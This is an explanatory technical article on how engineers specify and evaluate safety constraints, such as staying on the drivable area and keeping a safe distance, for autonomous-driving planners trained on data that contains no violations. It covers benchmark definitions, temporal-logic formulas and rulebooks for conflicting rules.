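# Specifying safety constraints for violations that the training data does not contain

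## Why the data may contain no violations

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, delivery drone or warehouse robot, chooses its own actions over long periods without a person directing each one. The people who build and license these systems want them to obey certain rules at all times, which engineers call safety constraints. A violation is any breach of a constraint, whether or not anyone is harmed. Many autonomous systems now learn their behaviour from recorded examples, which may not contain a single violation of a given constraint. Engineers then have to state the constraint, build it into the system and judge how well the system obeys it, all without an example of it being broken.

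Road vehicles are the best documented case. A car must keep its whole body on the drivable area, the surface where it is allowed and physically able to drive at that moment. A pavement lies outside the drivable area, and so does a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago. Suppose the car's planner, the component that chooses its path and speed, learned by imitation. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the method, engineers collect expert demonstrations, which pair situations with the expert's actions, and fit a program to reproduce those actions as closely as possible. If the experts are careful human drivers who never left the drivable area, their demonstrations contain no violations of the constraint.

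A count of violations means little without the exposure, the amount of operation in which a violation could have occurred. Dividing the count by the exposure gives a rate. Road safety agencies usually measure exposure in miles. The United States had 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. Researchers who test planners often count scenarios instead. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that gives a planner real sensor data from one moment of driving, then uses the path it plans to simulate the next four seconds. One of the checks is drivable-area compliance, which requires the car's footprint to remain within the drivable area (*MORE*, 2026). A planner that fails this check in one scene out of a hundred has a violation rate of 1% per scene. That rate can't be converted directly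 into a rate per mile, because the benchmark excludes easy scenes, those that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading.

Any such rate also applies only to the conditions (roads, weather, traffic and speeds) under which the developer allows the system to run, which the industry calls the operational design domain. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* that novel situations occur even inside a well-specified domain.

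### Five reasons for the absence

The simplest reason is that experts avoid the violation. Recordings of good drivers do contain risky moments, but the driver nearly always resolves them. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison measured a consequence of this in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026). A world model is a program that generates video of what will happen next, given the current view and the car's intended path. The team took 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a real collision and ran two existing world models from half a second before impact. The models generated a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes. In many of the others, the generated car left its given path or the gap to the other vehicle never closed, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished. The team's own model, trained on accident videos and routine driving in about equal parts, generated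 the collision in 86% of the scenes, but it also produced more false alarms (8% against 2% on collision-free clips from the same footage). These results are for collisions, but the same thing should happen with departures from the road. A careful driver who drifts towards the kerb steers back, so the recording shows drift followed by correction, never by a wheel on the pavement.

Sometimes a dataset contains no violations because it is too small. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for unusual situations, such as debris on the road or complicated construction zones. Their automatic criteria matched 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly a third of that. Presumably most of these situations ended without a violation. Public datasets are far smaller. The one behind NAVSIM holds 120 hours of driving,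 or 3,600 miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. If careful drivers left the drivable area once in 100,000 miles on average, about 96% of datasets that size would contain no departures.

A third possibility is that somebody removed the violations. NAVSIM multiplies a planner's score by zero if the car leaves the drivable area, and its developers dropped every scene in which the human driver's own path scored below 0.8. This filter removes every scene with a recorded human departure, so the perfect human compliance in NAVSIM's results is a product of the selection. The developers reasonably wanted every remaining scene to have an acceptable solution, and they wanted to remove annotation errors, such as a map that draws the kerb half a metre too far into the road and so records a departure that never happened. But the filter discards real departures along with the false ones. *MORE* describes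 a related feature of the benchmark's second version, which waives a planner's penalty on any criterion that the human driver also broke in that scene.

The data may also contain no violations because the situation did not exist when the data was collected. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of e-scooters, which were in no driving dataset when they first appeared on the streets. The drivable area can change overnight when a crew closes a lane. The robotaxi recalls of 2026, which a later section covers, mainly concerned closed freeway lanes.

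The last reason is that the data may contain violations that nobody labelled. In *SinD 2.0*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared nine driving datasets, including nuScenes, Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuPlan, and found risk labels only in their own. Applying a rule afterwards can recover some of the missing labels. In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) computed the position of each vehicle's outer tyre relative to solid lane lines, which German law forbids drivers to cross. The calculation flagged 0.88% of the 12.9 million road users in nuPlan's training data, about 113,000, as crossing one. An unknown share of these is noise. In Lyft's dataset, the same calculation produced crossings of more than three metres, which the team attributed to errors in the vehicles' recorded size or orientation.

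NAVSIM draws its scenes from nuPlan, so the same body of recordings yields more than a hundred thousand apparent line crossings under one procedure and no human violations under another. The measures differ, since crossing a solid line need not take a car off the drivable area, and Kurenkov and colleagues also counted all the surrounding traffic. Still, the contrast is a good reason to ask why a dataset has no violations before drawing conclusions from their absence. The remedy also depends on the cause. More recording of the same kind helps when the dataset is too small, but it does little when the drivers are experts who will keep avoiding the violation, and nothing when a filter will remove any violations recorded.

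### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"The car stays on the road" can answer three different questions: what the rule requires, whether the planner has learned to obey it, and how strong the evidence is that it does. These questions need separate answers because a planner may obey a badly written rule perfectly, or obey a good rule while its developers have almost no evidence that it does.

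Recordings of careful drivers fit too many rules to show which one is intended. If every recorded car stayed at least 30 centimetres from the edge, the data fit "stay on the drivable area", "stay 30 centimetres inside it" and "stay near the middle of the lane" equally well. The rule may also need exceptions. Xu and colleagues note that a car might reasonably go partly off the road to avoid an emergency, but a dataset without such emergencies cannot show how far it may go. People therefore have to write the rule down, which they can do without having seen it broken. Checking what they wrote is harder, because a faulty formula that tests only the centre of the car and ignores its corners will return "satisfied" on every recording of a careful driver, as the correct formula does.

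*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that training reduces error in the situations the expert visited, but in operation the learner's own small errors carry it into situations the expert never demonstrated, where the errors can compound. For example, a planner that has drifted very close to the kerb may have no training example of how to get back.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, quantify a second part of the difficulty. Training adjusts a neural network in small steps, each following an average over n samples, (1/n) ΣXᵢ, where Xᵢ is the gradient from sample i, the direction in which that sample pushes the network's parameters. Liu and Feng suppose that a share ρ of the samples is safety-critical and that the gradients from the other, ordinary samples average out to zero, so ordinary driving adds noise to the step but no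 direction. If ordinary gradients are also about as large (in mean square) as critical ones, the variance of the full average is at least 1/ρ times what it would be with the ordinary samples' contributions set to zero. For ρ of one in a million, that is a factor of a million. The assumption about size is the weak point, and Liu and Feng defend it mainly for early training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. If ρ is zero, the sum has no safety-critical term, whatever the size of the gradients. Their critical set includes near misses that the driver avoided, so recordings of good drivers have some value, but they argue that training needs the failures too. *SAFER* (2026) likewise argues that, for planners that rely on world models, the experience that would correct the model's errors consists of failures.

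NAVSIM's results show how much this matters in practice. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports drivable-area compliance that ranges from 92.8% for a planner from 2022 to 99.1% for the best in 2026, compared with 100% for human drivers. That is a large improvement, but the best planners still leave the drivable area in roughly a hundred of the benchmark's 12,000 test scenes. Some of the newer planners learn from simulated scores as well as imitation, so missing demonstrations don't explain all the remaining failures.

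The absence of violations from the training data tells us about the human drivers and whoever filtered the recordings, but it is no evidence about the planner, which was not driving. The planner has to be judged on its own record, and even a clean record is ambiguous, because a planner that never leaves the road and one that leaves it once in a million miles will both usually have a clean record after ten thousand miles. A rough guide called the rule of three, explained in a later section, converts a clean record into an upper limit on the violation rate. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles, and Liu and Feng put the distance needed to validate a vehicle at that level in the hundreds of millions of miles, sometimes hundreds of billions. Leaving the drivable area is surely more common than a fatal crash, so validating a planner on that rule takes fewer miles, but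 the same reasoning applies.

### Rare events and conditions never sampled

A violation can be missing from the data for two reasons. It may be a rare event in known conditions, such as a car clipping the kerb once in a hundred thousand passes on a wet bend in a city where the fleet drives every day. Or it may come from conditions that nobody sampled. For example, if a planner's recordings all come from summer, they don't include the first heavy snow, which hides the kerb completely.

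Engineers have long called difficult situations of both sorts corner cases, usually defining the term by example. In October 2025, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann proposed a definition based on the training data in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. They define a corner case as an input unlike anything in the training set. Formally, if x is a sensor reading, such as a camera image, and y is its correct label, the pair is a corner case when P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of readings and labels in the training data. They distinguish semantic corner cases, in which an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise familiar picture, from co-variate ones, in which the objects are familiar but the whole picture has changed, as in fog.

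Under this definition, a situation can be dangerous without being a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues class a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car as a risky scenario. The training data may well include it, and it can still end in a collision. A scene can also be entirely new and carry no added risk. Whether a situation is a corner case depends on the training data, regardless of how rare it is on the road, so it stops being one once engineers add examples of it to that data. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) instead labels a situation in its dataset "long-tail" when it is infrequent in a reference dataset. Night driving qualifies because 88% of the scenarios took place by day. A planner trained on that reference data would have seen some night driving, so night would not be a corner case in Schmidt and colleagues' sense.

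The ≈ in the definition leaves the boundary vague, as the researchers' own experiments show. They trained on clear-weather street images and tested whether a detector could tell artificially fogged images from clear ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. It scored 68 for the lightest fog and 98.5 for the densest. The light fog also did less harm to the system's ability to recognise what was in the image, which is consistent with it being hardly a corner case. The definition also covers only single sensor readings and leaves behaviour over time to future work, so it doesn't address a planner that drives off the road through a sequence of images that each look ordinary.

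Still, the distinction determines what further driving can achieve. If an event is rare in known conditions, more miles in those conditions will eventually record it or lower its highest plausible rate. Those miles do neither for events in conditions that were never sampled. A million summer miles without the car leaving the road limit how often it plausibly does so in summer, but if the developer's operating conditions include snow, the rate in snow could be almost anything.

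## Writing "stay on the drivable area" as a formula

The rule "stay on the drivable area" refers only to where the car is and where the road ends. Engineers turn the rule into a calculation so that a computer can check it. A geometric part produces one number for each moment, and a logical part combines those numbers over time.

### From an outline to one number

The calculation starts from the car's outline seen from above, which most tools simplify to a rectangle. For a car of length L and width W, centred at c and pointing in direction θ, the corners lie at c + R(θ)(±L/2, ±W/2), where R(θ) rotates a point through the angle θ. The calculation also needs a map that stores the drivable area as polygons, typically one for each stretch of lane. Software has to merge neighbouring polygons first, because otherwise a car changing lanes would seem to cross an edge of the drivable area at the line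 between them.

The next step is to compute the signed distance from each corner to the boundary of the merged area. Its size is the distance to the nearest point of the boundary, and its sign is positive if the corner lies inside the area and negative if it lies outside. To find the size, a program computes the distance from the corner to each straight edge of the boundary and keeps the smallest. On an edge from a to b, the point nearest to a corner p is a + u(b − a), where u = (p − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|², limited to the range from 0 to 1 so that the point stays on the edge. To find the sign, the program draws a ray from the corner in any direction and counts how often it crosses the boundary. An odd count means that the corner is inside. Some software reverses the sign. For example, *map_features.py*, a metrics file from a simulation project, gives off-road corners the larger values and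 so keeps the maximum over the corners.

When distances inside the area are positive, the constraint uses the smallest of the four corner distances, d(t) = min(d₁(t), d₂(t), d₃(t), d₄(t)). If d(t) is 0.40 metres, every corner is at least 40 centimetres inside the area. If it is −0.05 metres, the worst corner is 5 centimetres outside.

Checking the four corners is enough when the drivable area is convex, meaning it has no notches or holes. But the tip of a narrow traffic island can reach the side of a car between its front and rear corners while all four distances stay positive. Foretellix's *Off Road Checker*, a tool for evaluating simulated drives, also measures from the midpoints of the car's edges, which makes missing such a violation less likely but still possible.

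### Adding time

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for stating what measured quantities must do over time. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) gives its grammar. The smallest formulas have the form f > 0, where f is anything a program can compute from the measurements. Larger formulas combine these with "not", "and" and "or" and with three time operators, "always", "eventually" and "until". A time operator can carry an interval in seconds from the present, so always[2,3] (v > 5) is true now if the speed v stays above 5 between two and three seconds from now.

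Each formula also has a margin, known as robustness in the technical literature. The margin is positive if the formula is true and negative if it is false, and its size shows how far the measurements are from changing that result.

The margin of f > 0 is the value of f. "Not" swaps true and false, so it flips the margin's sign. "φ and ψ" fails if either part fails, so its margin is the smaller of the two parts' margins. "φ or ψ" holds if either part holds, so its margin is the larger of the two. "Always" is an "and" over every moment in the interval, so its margin is the minimum over time. "Eventually" is an "or" over the same moments, so its margin is the maximum. "φ until ψ" is true if ψ holds at some moment t′ and φ holds at every moment before t′. For a given t′, this is an "and", so its margin is the minimum of ψ's margin at t′ and φ's margins at all earlier moments. Any t′ will do,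 so the formula's margin is the largest of these minima.

| Formula | True at time t if | Margin m at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f > 0 | f is positive at t | f(t) |
| not φ | φ is false at t | −m(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t | min(m(φ, t), m(ψ, t)) |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at t | max(m(φ, t), m(ψ, t)) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment from t+a to t+b | smallest m(φ, t′) in that interval |
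| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment from t+a to t+b | largest m(φ, t′) in that interval |
| φ until[0,b] ψ | ψ is true at some t′ from t to t+b, and φ at every moment from t until just before t′ | largest, over t′, of the smaller of m(ψ, t′) and the lowest m(φ, t″) before t′ |

The drivable-area rule for a drive of T seconds is then

always[0,T] (d ≥ 0).

The grammar has only strict comparisons, but "d ≥ 0" can be written as "not (−d > 0)", whose margin is −(−d) = d. The margin of the whole rule is therefore the minimum of d(t) over the drive, which is how close the car came to the edge or, if negative, how far over the edge it went.

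Suppose a car drifts towards the kerb on its right over two seconds. The signed distances, in metres, might be these:

| Time (s) | Front left | Front right | Rear left | Rear right | d(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.28 | 0.48 | 2.38 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 2.10 | 0.30 | 2.28 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 1.91 | 0.11 | 2.12 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.05 | 1.96 | 0.16 | −0.05 |

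The smallest value in the last column is −0.05, so the car has violated the rule by 5 centimetres. Over the first 1.5 seconds, the margin is 0.11 metres and the rule holds. A minimum can't change by more than the largest change in its inputs, so if every distance is accurate to within 10 centimetres, the rule actually held for the first 1.5 seconds. The final violation is less certain, since an error of 6 centimetres would reverse it.

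A tolerance ε replaces d ≥ 0 with d + ε ≥ 0 and raises the margin by exactly ε. With a tolerance of 0.30 metres, the margin of the same drive is +0.25, and the violation disappears. Engineers can also require the car to stay at least 0.20 metres inside the drivable area. The margin then falls to −0.25, and the car first violates the rule at 1.5 seconds, while it is still on the road.

Tolerances can also apply to time. The formula always[0,T] (eventually[0,0.5] (d ≥ 0)) allows the car to leave the drivable area as long as it returns within half a second. The record in the example ends when the car leaves the road, so it doesn't show whether the car satisfied this formula. Autoware's *Boundary Departure Checker*, part of an open-source driving system, uses a lateral margin of only 1 centimetre by default, but it also requires a change in status to persist for some time, so that noisy predictions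 don't switch the warning on and off.

Programs evaluate these formulas only at sampled moments. In the last half second of the example, the front right corner moves towards the kerb at 0.32 metres per second, so a check that runs ten times a second could miss an excursion of a centimetre or two, which is small compared with the other errors.

### Paths that nobody has driven

The formula classified the distances in the example even though they are invented. A program that learned to distinguish staying on the road from leaving it would need examples of both, but the formula needs only the map, the car's dimensions and a path. The path can come from a recording, a simulator or a planner's list of options.

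Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, used this to get labelled failures from recordings that showed only correct driving. They started with a library of about 16,000 four-second paths. For each training scene, they kept the paths that stayed within 1 metre of the human driver's path on average and scored them with the rules of NAVSIM's second version. In 85.8% of the training samples, at least one path that averaged between 0.3 and 1 metre from the human's scored zero. NAVSIM's rules also cover collisions, driving direction and red lights, so the share of samples with a path that failed by leaving the road is at most 85.8%.

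The same freedom helps engineers catch faulty formulas that recordings of careful drivers can't expose, such as the one that tests only the centre of the car. Reimann and colleagues used their own tool, STL Debugger, which needs no recordings. It constructs a signal that satisfies a given formula, and the engineer judges whether that signal should satisfy the formula. Their early definition of danger between two vehicles proved too loose when the tool produced a pair too far apart to affect each other. The tool can also compare two versions of a formula by constructing a signal that satisfies one and violates the other. For the centre-only and four-corner rules, such a signal would describe a car driving with two wheels on the pavement.

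### How benchmarks define compliance

Published benchmarks differ in how they define even this simple rule. In nuPlan, the source of NAVSIM's scenes, a planner drives in simulation for up to 15 seconds. According to its documentation (nuPlan, 2023), the drive fails if, in any frame, a corner of the car's box is more than 0.3 metres from the nearest drivable area. The developers allow this much because the box is slightly larger than the car. NAVSIM has no such tolerance. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) counts lanes, intersections and parking areas as drivable, and the car fails if one corner is outside them at any point in the four simulated seconds. The drift in the example would pass nuPlan's check but fail NAVSIM's.

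Human drivers sometimes fail both checks. In *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), recorded human driving replayed in nuPlan scored 98% on drivable-area compliance. Humans scored 97.0% on the unfiltered scenes from which NAVSIM takes its training set, and reached 100% only after the filtering described in the previous section. The 2024 supplement by Dauner and colleagues links these off-road failures to the oversized box. If that is right, a tolerance mainly corrects a measurement error, but 0.3 metres may be too much. If the box is 10 centimetres too wide on each side, a car could have 20 centimetres of its real bodywork over the kerb and still pass.

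Both benchmarks turn the result into a 0 or a 1 and multiply the rest of the score by it. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) lists nuPlan's other multipliers as at-fault collisions, driving direction and making some progress. All the multipliers apply to a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2). A single frame with a corner 31 centimetres outside the area therefore reduces the score for the whole drive to zero, while breaking the speed limit from start to finish lowers it by at most 4/16. The 0-or-1 result also discards the margin, so a car that ends up in a field scores the same as one that exceeds the tolerance by a centimetre.

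NAVSIM's second version adds a multiplier for red lights and another for driving direction. With the abbreviations spelled out, the formula in *DriveWLA* (2026) is

score = collisions × drivable area × direction × traffic lights × (5 progress + 5 time to collision + 2 lane keeping + 2 comfort relative to past motion + 2 consistency between successive plans) / 16.

*SV-WAM* (2026) describes a planner with a training term aimed at drivable-area failures, because a single such failure reduces a scene's score to zero. If the human driver also failed a criterion, the evaluator waives it by setting the planner's result on that criterion to 1 before the multiplication. *WA-JEPA* (2026) separates scores by evaluator version because a corrected evaluator recomputes both halves of the formula after applying this waiver. Two published scores for the second version may therefore not be comparable.

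Other tools differ even more in what they treat as road. Autoware's *EPDMS Metrics* describes an adaptation of the NAVSIM score to Autoware's maps, and CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics* documents an older benchmark for the CARLA driving simulator.

| Definition | Surface that counts | What it measures | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Mapped drivable area | Corners | 0.3 m |
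| NAVSIM, in Dauner and colleagues | Lanes, intersections, parking areas | Corners | None |
| Autoware | Lanes in either direction, shoulders, intersections, hatched markings, car parks | Corners | Gaps between the mapped surface and the road border, for corners up to 3 m from the border |
| Foretellix | Outermost lanes, pavements, shoulders | Corners and midpoints of edges | 2 m inside junctions |
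| CARLA | Road | Area of the car outside the road | A threshold area |

A car driving along the pavement passes Foretellix's check but fails NAVSIM's. To interpret a planner's 99% drivable-area compliance, readers need to know which of these definitions was used.

### A harder rule: safe distance

The edge of the road does not move, but a rule about other traffic has to account for several moving objects at once. ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving, describes 24 critical scenarios for motorway traffic. There is one for each combination of three road sections (main roadway, merge zone, exit zone), two actions by the car under test (keeping its lane or changing it) and four actions by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating, decelerating). Reimann and colleagues wrote these scenarios as formulas in signal temporal logic.

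All the formulas depend on a definition of danger. The team took it from a framework called responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, which defines the safe distance as the shortest gap at which the rear car can still avoid a crash by braking comfortably if the car in front brakes as hard as it can:

safe distance = max(0, v_r τ + a τ²/2 + (v_r + a τ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, τ is the rear car's reaction time, a is its maximum acceleration before it reacts, b is its comfortable braking rate and B is the front car's hardest braking rate. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. With the team's values (τ = 0.6 s, a = 5, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s²) and both cars at 100 km/h, the terms are 16.7 + 0.9 + 78.9 − 48.2, or about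 48 metres. A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in danger when they are too close in both directions at once for at least a duration δ.

A dangerous cut-in is then written as "the other car is not in the same lane now, and eventually (there is danger, and eventually[0,δ] (the other car is in the same lane and ahead))". The inner "eventually" requires the other car to be in the lane within δ of the danger, so a lane change a minute later doesn't count. For the scenario where the tested car stays in its lane, the team adds "keeps its lane until danger". These formulas rely on "eventually" and "until" because they describe situations that a test should contain, whereas traffic rules mostly use "always".

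A rule for the planner can use the same parts. The formula always[0,T] (eventually[0,k] (not danger)) gives the planner k seconds to restore the gap, though someone has to choose k. The simpler formula always[0,T] (not danger) is too strict, because another driver can cause a violation by cutting in.

The formula "φ until ψ" is immediately true if ψ is already true, whether or not φ holds. In early trials, recordings that began with two cars too close together satisfied most of the formulas trivially, so the team added a condition that the cars must start out safe for a set time.

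The team then tested the formulas on highD, a dataset of vehicle movements that drones recorded above German motorways. They found 32,398 pairs of cars that were initially at a safe distance for 0.6 seconds and later came into danger. The formulas that followed the natural reading of the standard matched only 74.2% of them, which shows that a careful, literal translation of an expert document can miss a quarter of the cases it should catch. The standard treats acceleration and deceleration as differences in speed between the two vehicles. When the team also counted a vehicle that was actually speeding up or slowing down, the share rose to 93.5%. Loosening the conditions on which car had to be in front raised it to 96.1%. These percentages measure how well the standard's categories cover the team's own definition of danger, not how well that definition predicts crashes.

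Different translations of the same words into formulas can also produce counts that differ by a large factor. Reimann and colleagues' formula found 9,364 cut-ins in highD, which they compared with counts from two earlier projects. One project had found 144 when it required a time to collision below 4 seconds, and 7,219 when it required the following car to be less than 2 seconds behind. The other had found 1,017 with no test of danger but stricter conditions on the manoeuvre.

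A formula can be true and false in the right situations and still have a misleading margin. "Too close to the car ahead" is true when the spacing g is at least 0 (the other car is in front) and at most the required spacing. For two 5-metre cars at 100 km/h, measured from front bumper to front bumper, the required spacing is about 53 metres. The margin of this conjunction is min(g, 53 − g), which is largest at a spacing of 26.5 metres and falls to 10 at 10 metres, so the more dangerous situation gets the smaller margin. Reimann and colleagues fix this by comparing reciprocals. The margin becomes 1/g − 1/53, which keeps the same sign but rises from 0.019 at 26.5 metres to 0.081 at 10 metres.

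### Vague words, exceptions and old maps

The constants in the safe-distance formula are choices, although the formula looks like physics. Reimann and colleagues set the comfortable braking rate so that the safe distance would roughly match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. With a rate of 4 m/s² instead of 6, the safe distance at 100 km/h would be 88 metres.

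The law seldom gives such numbers. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, quotes the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front, and asks how large that is. One earlier verification project had simply assumed 5 metres, which, as Rizaldi points out, nobody had shown to be safe. The German rule on overtaking is even vaguer, requiring sufficient clearance to the side, a return to the right-hand lane as soon as possible, and no danger to the traffic behind. Rizaldi first wrote rules of this kind in temporal logic with the basic statements undefined, then defined those statements exactly in terms of lanes, the space each vehicle occupies and a safe-distance expression with a machine-checked proof. Someone still has to judge what "sufficient" means,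 but only in a few definitions that a lawyer or regulator can inspect.

Exceptions are harder to confine. A driver may pull partly off the road for an ambulance, and a formula can allow for that: always[0,T] ((d ≥ 0) or (emergency and d ≥ −0.5)). But "emergency" then needs a definition that a computer can check, and a mistake in that definition would allow the exception at the wrong times. Autoware's lane-keeping metric shows how exceptions build up. A car normally fails if it is more than 0.5 metres from the centre of its lane for 2 seconds or longer. Autoware exempts intersections, slow queues, the 1.5 seconds after a queue starts moving, and any period when the indicators or hazard lights are on, plus one second before and after. The last exemption means that a car with its hazard lights always on would never fail.

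Whether a maneuver needs an exception sometimes depends on the map's definition of drivable area. Autoware's list of drivable surfaces includes shoulders but NAVSIM's does not, so pulling onto a shoulder for the same ambulance complies with the rule under Autoware's definition and violates it under NAVSIM's. The next section discusses whether a rule about emergency vehicles should take priority over the drivable-area rule.

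The map can also be out of date. The formula compares the car with the stored polygon, so if a crew closes a lane and nobody updates the map, d(t) stays positive as the car drives into the roadworks. nuPlan's data includes labels for traffic cones and barriers, but its drivable-area check uses only the map. A car that drives between two cones into a closed lane therefore passes the check, although hitting one cone would halve its score through the collision multiplier.

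In principle, this is easy to fix by subtracting the closed section from the drivable area, so that the polygon changes with time while the formula stays the same. But the car then has to recognise the closure from its sensor data, and a formula about polygons does not help with that.

### Rules about objects, systems that receive pixels

Many planners take camera images and laser measurements directly as input, but the rules refer to lanes, kerbs, pedestrians and stop signs, which are not labelled in the sensor data. Toledo (2025), in *SD4AS*, calls this the semantic gap and argues that it prevents developers from stating safety requirements formally and checking them automatically.

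Toledo puts a scene graph between the sensors and the rules, and the rules refer to the graph. A scene graph lists the things in a scene and the relations between them, such as "the car is in the left lane" or "the traffic light controls this lane". It can also record attributes, such as the light being red. Toledo combines a language for querying scene graphs with linear temporal logic over finite sequences, which is related to signal temporal logic and uses true-or-false statements at each step. In the combined language, "the car cannot be out of the road" is a condition on the graph that must hold at every step.

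The language can express 76% of the rules in Virginia's driving code. In tests with the CARLA simulator, a monitor using these rules caught a learned driving system driving onto the median after it missed the entrance to its lane following a left turn. The rule needed no earlier example of a car on a median, because the graph showed that the car was not in any lane. Toledo also reports fewer infractions after using such rules to retrain two driving systems and to correct the controls of three while they drove. Later sections examine both methods.

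The 76% figure measures what the language can express, not how often a graph is correct. In a simulator, a program can build the graph from the simulator's record of where everything is. On a real road, the graph has to come from camera images, and Toledo extracts it using models that process images and text together. If the model mistakes a median for a lane, the monitor will pass a car that drives along the median. The graph also loses precision. The formula has only true and false values to work with, so it has no margin, and "in the lane" doesn't distinguish a car in the middle from one 5 centimetres from the edge.

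## Which rule yields, and what rate of violation is tolerated

A car must obey many rules at once, and sometimes no path satisfies them all. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) describe a pedestrian who walks into the lane of an automated car. The car has no way to avoid a collision while staying in its lane and above the minimum speed limit. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Even if the car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop, so it would reach the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. It can miss the pedestrian only by crossing into the next lane.

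Engineers could join "never hit anyone" and "never cross the line" with an "and", but the combined formula is false for both the braking path and the swerving path, so its truth value can't be used to choose between them. Its margin, the smaller of the two rules' margins, can rank the wrong path higher. If the braking path overlaps the pedestrian by 0.3 metres and the swerving path crosses the line by 0.8 metres, the combined margins are −0.3 and −0.8, and a planner that picks the larger margin hits the pedestrian. An exception for pedestrians would fix this case, but every other pair of rules that can conflict would need its own exception.

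### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019), from the self-driving car company nuTonomy, proposes ranking the rules instead. It defines a rulebook as a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome complies and rises with the seriousness of the breach. No situation is infeasible under a rulebook, because the car takes the least bad outcome even when all of them are bad.

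The choice of score determines what the car does once it can no longer comply. If a speed-limit rule scores 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, a car that has to speed has no reason to keep the violation short. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as it can. For the drivable-area rule, the score could be how far the car's furthest corner goes over the edge.

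The rulebook may rank one rule above another, rank the two equally, or leave their order unspecified, so the priority order may be partial. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more seriously than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less seriously. When the rulebook ranks every rule strictly, outcomes are compared as in alphabetical order, by the top rule first and by each lower rule only if the outcomes tie on all the rules above it.

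One of their examples concerns a car that comes up behind a stationary vehicle. Here is a version with three paths and invented distances, in which the car should leave a gap of 1 metre when it passes a van:

| Path | Blocked by the van | Shortfall in the gap (m) | Distance over the lane line (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
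| Pull out around the van | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

If "don't get stuck" ranks highest and the rulebook does not rank the gap against the lane line, either way of passing the van is better than stopping. Neither way is better than the other, so the developer may choose. If the gap outranks the line, the car crosses the line to keep its distance from the van, and if the order is reversed, it stays in its lane and passes closer. Censi and colleagues saw the same reversal when they ran both rulebooks on the planner for nuTonomy's research car. If "don't get stuck" ranked lowest, the car would wait behind the van for as long as the van stayed there.

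A strict ranking does not allow a small violation of a higher rule to prevent a large violation of a lower one. If the rule about the gap outranks the rule about the line, the car will go as far over the line as it must to gain the last centimetre of the gap. Engineers who want a trade-off can rank two rules equally and add their scores with weights. Censi and colleagues did this for a car that had to change lanes near a junction. They added a penalty for changing lanes too late to a penalty for turning sharply, and the car's path depended on the relative weight of the two.

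The same strictness affects the ambulance example from the previous section. Ranking "make way for emergency vehicles" above "stay on the drivable area" would have a car pull half a metre onto an empty verge, which seems right, but it would also send the car several metres into a field if that gave the ambulance slightly more room. A rulebook can keep the written exception's half-metre limit by splitting the drivable-area rule in two. "Never more than half a metre outside" then ranks above the ambulance rule, and "never outside at all" ranks below it. Pedestrian safety ranks above all three.

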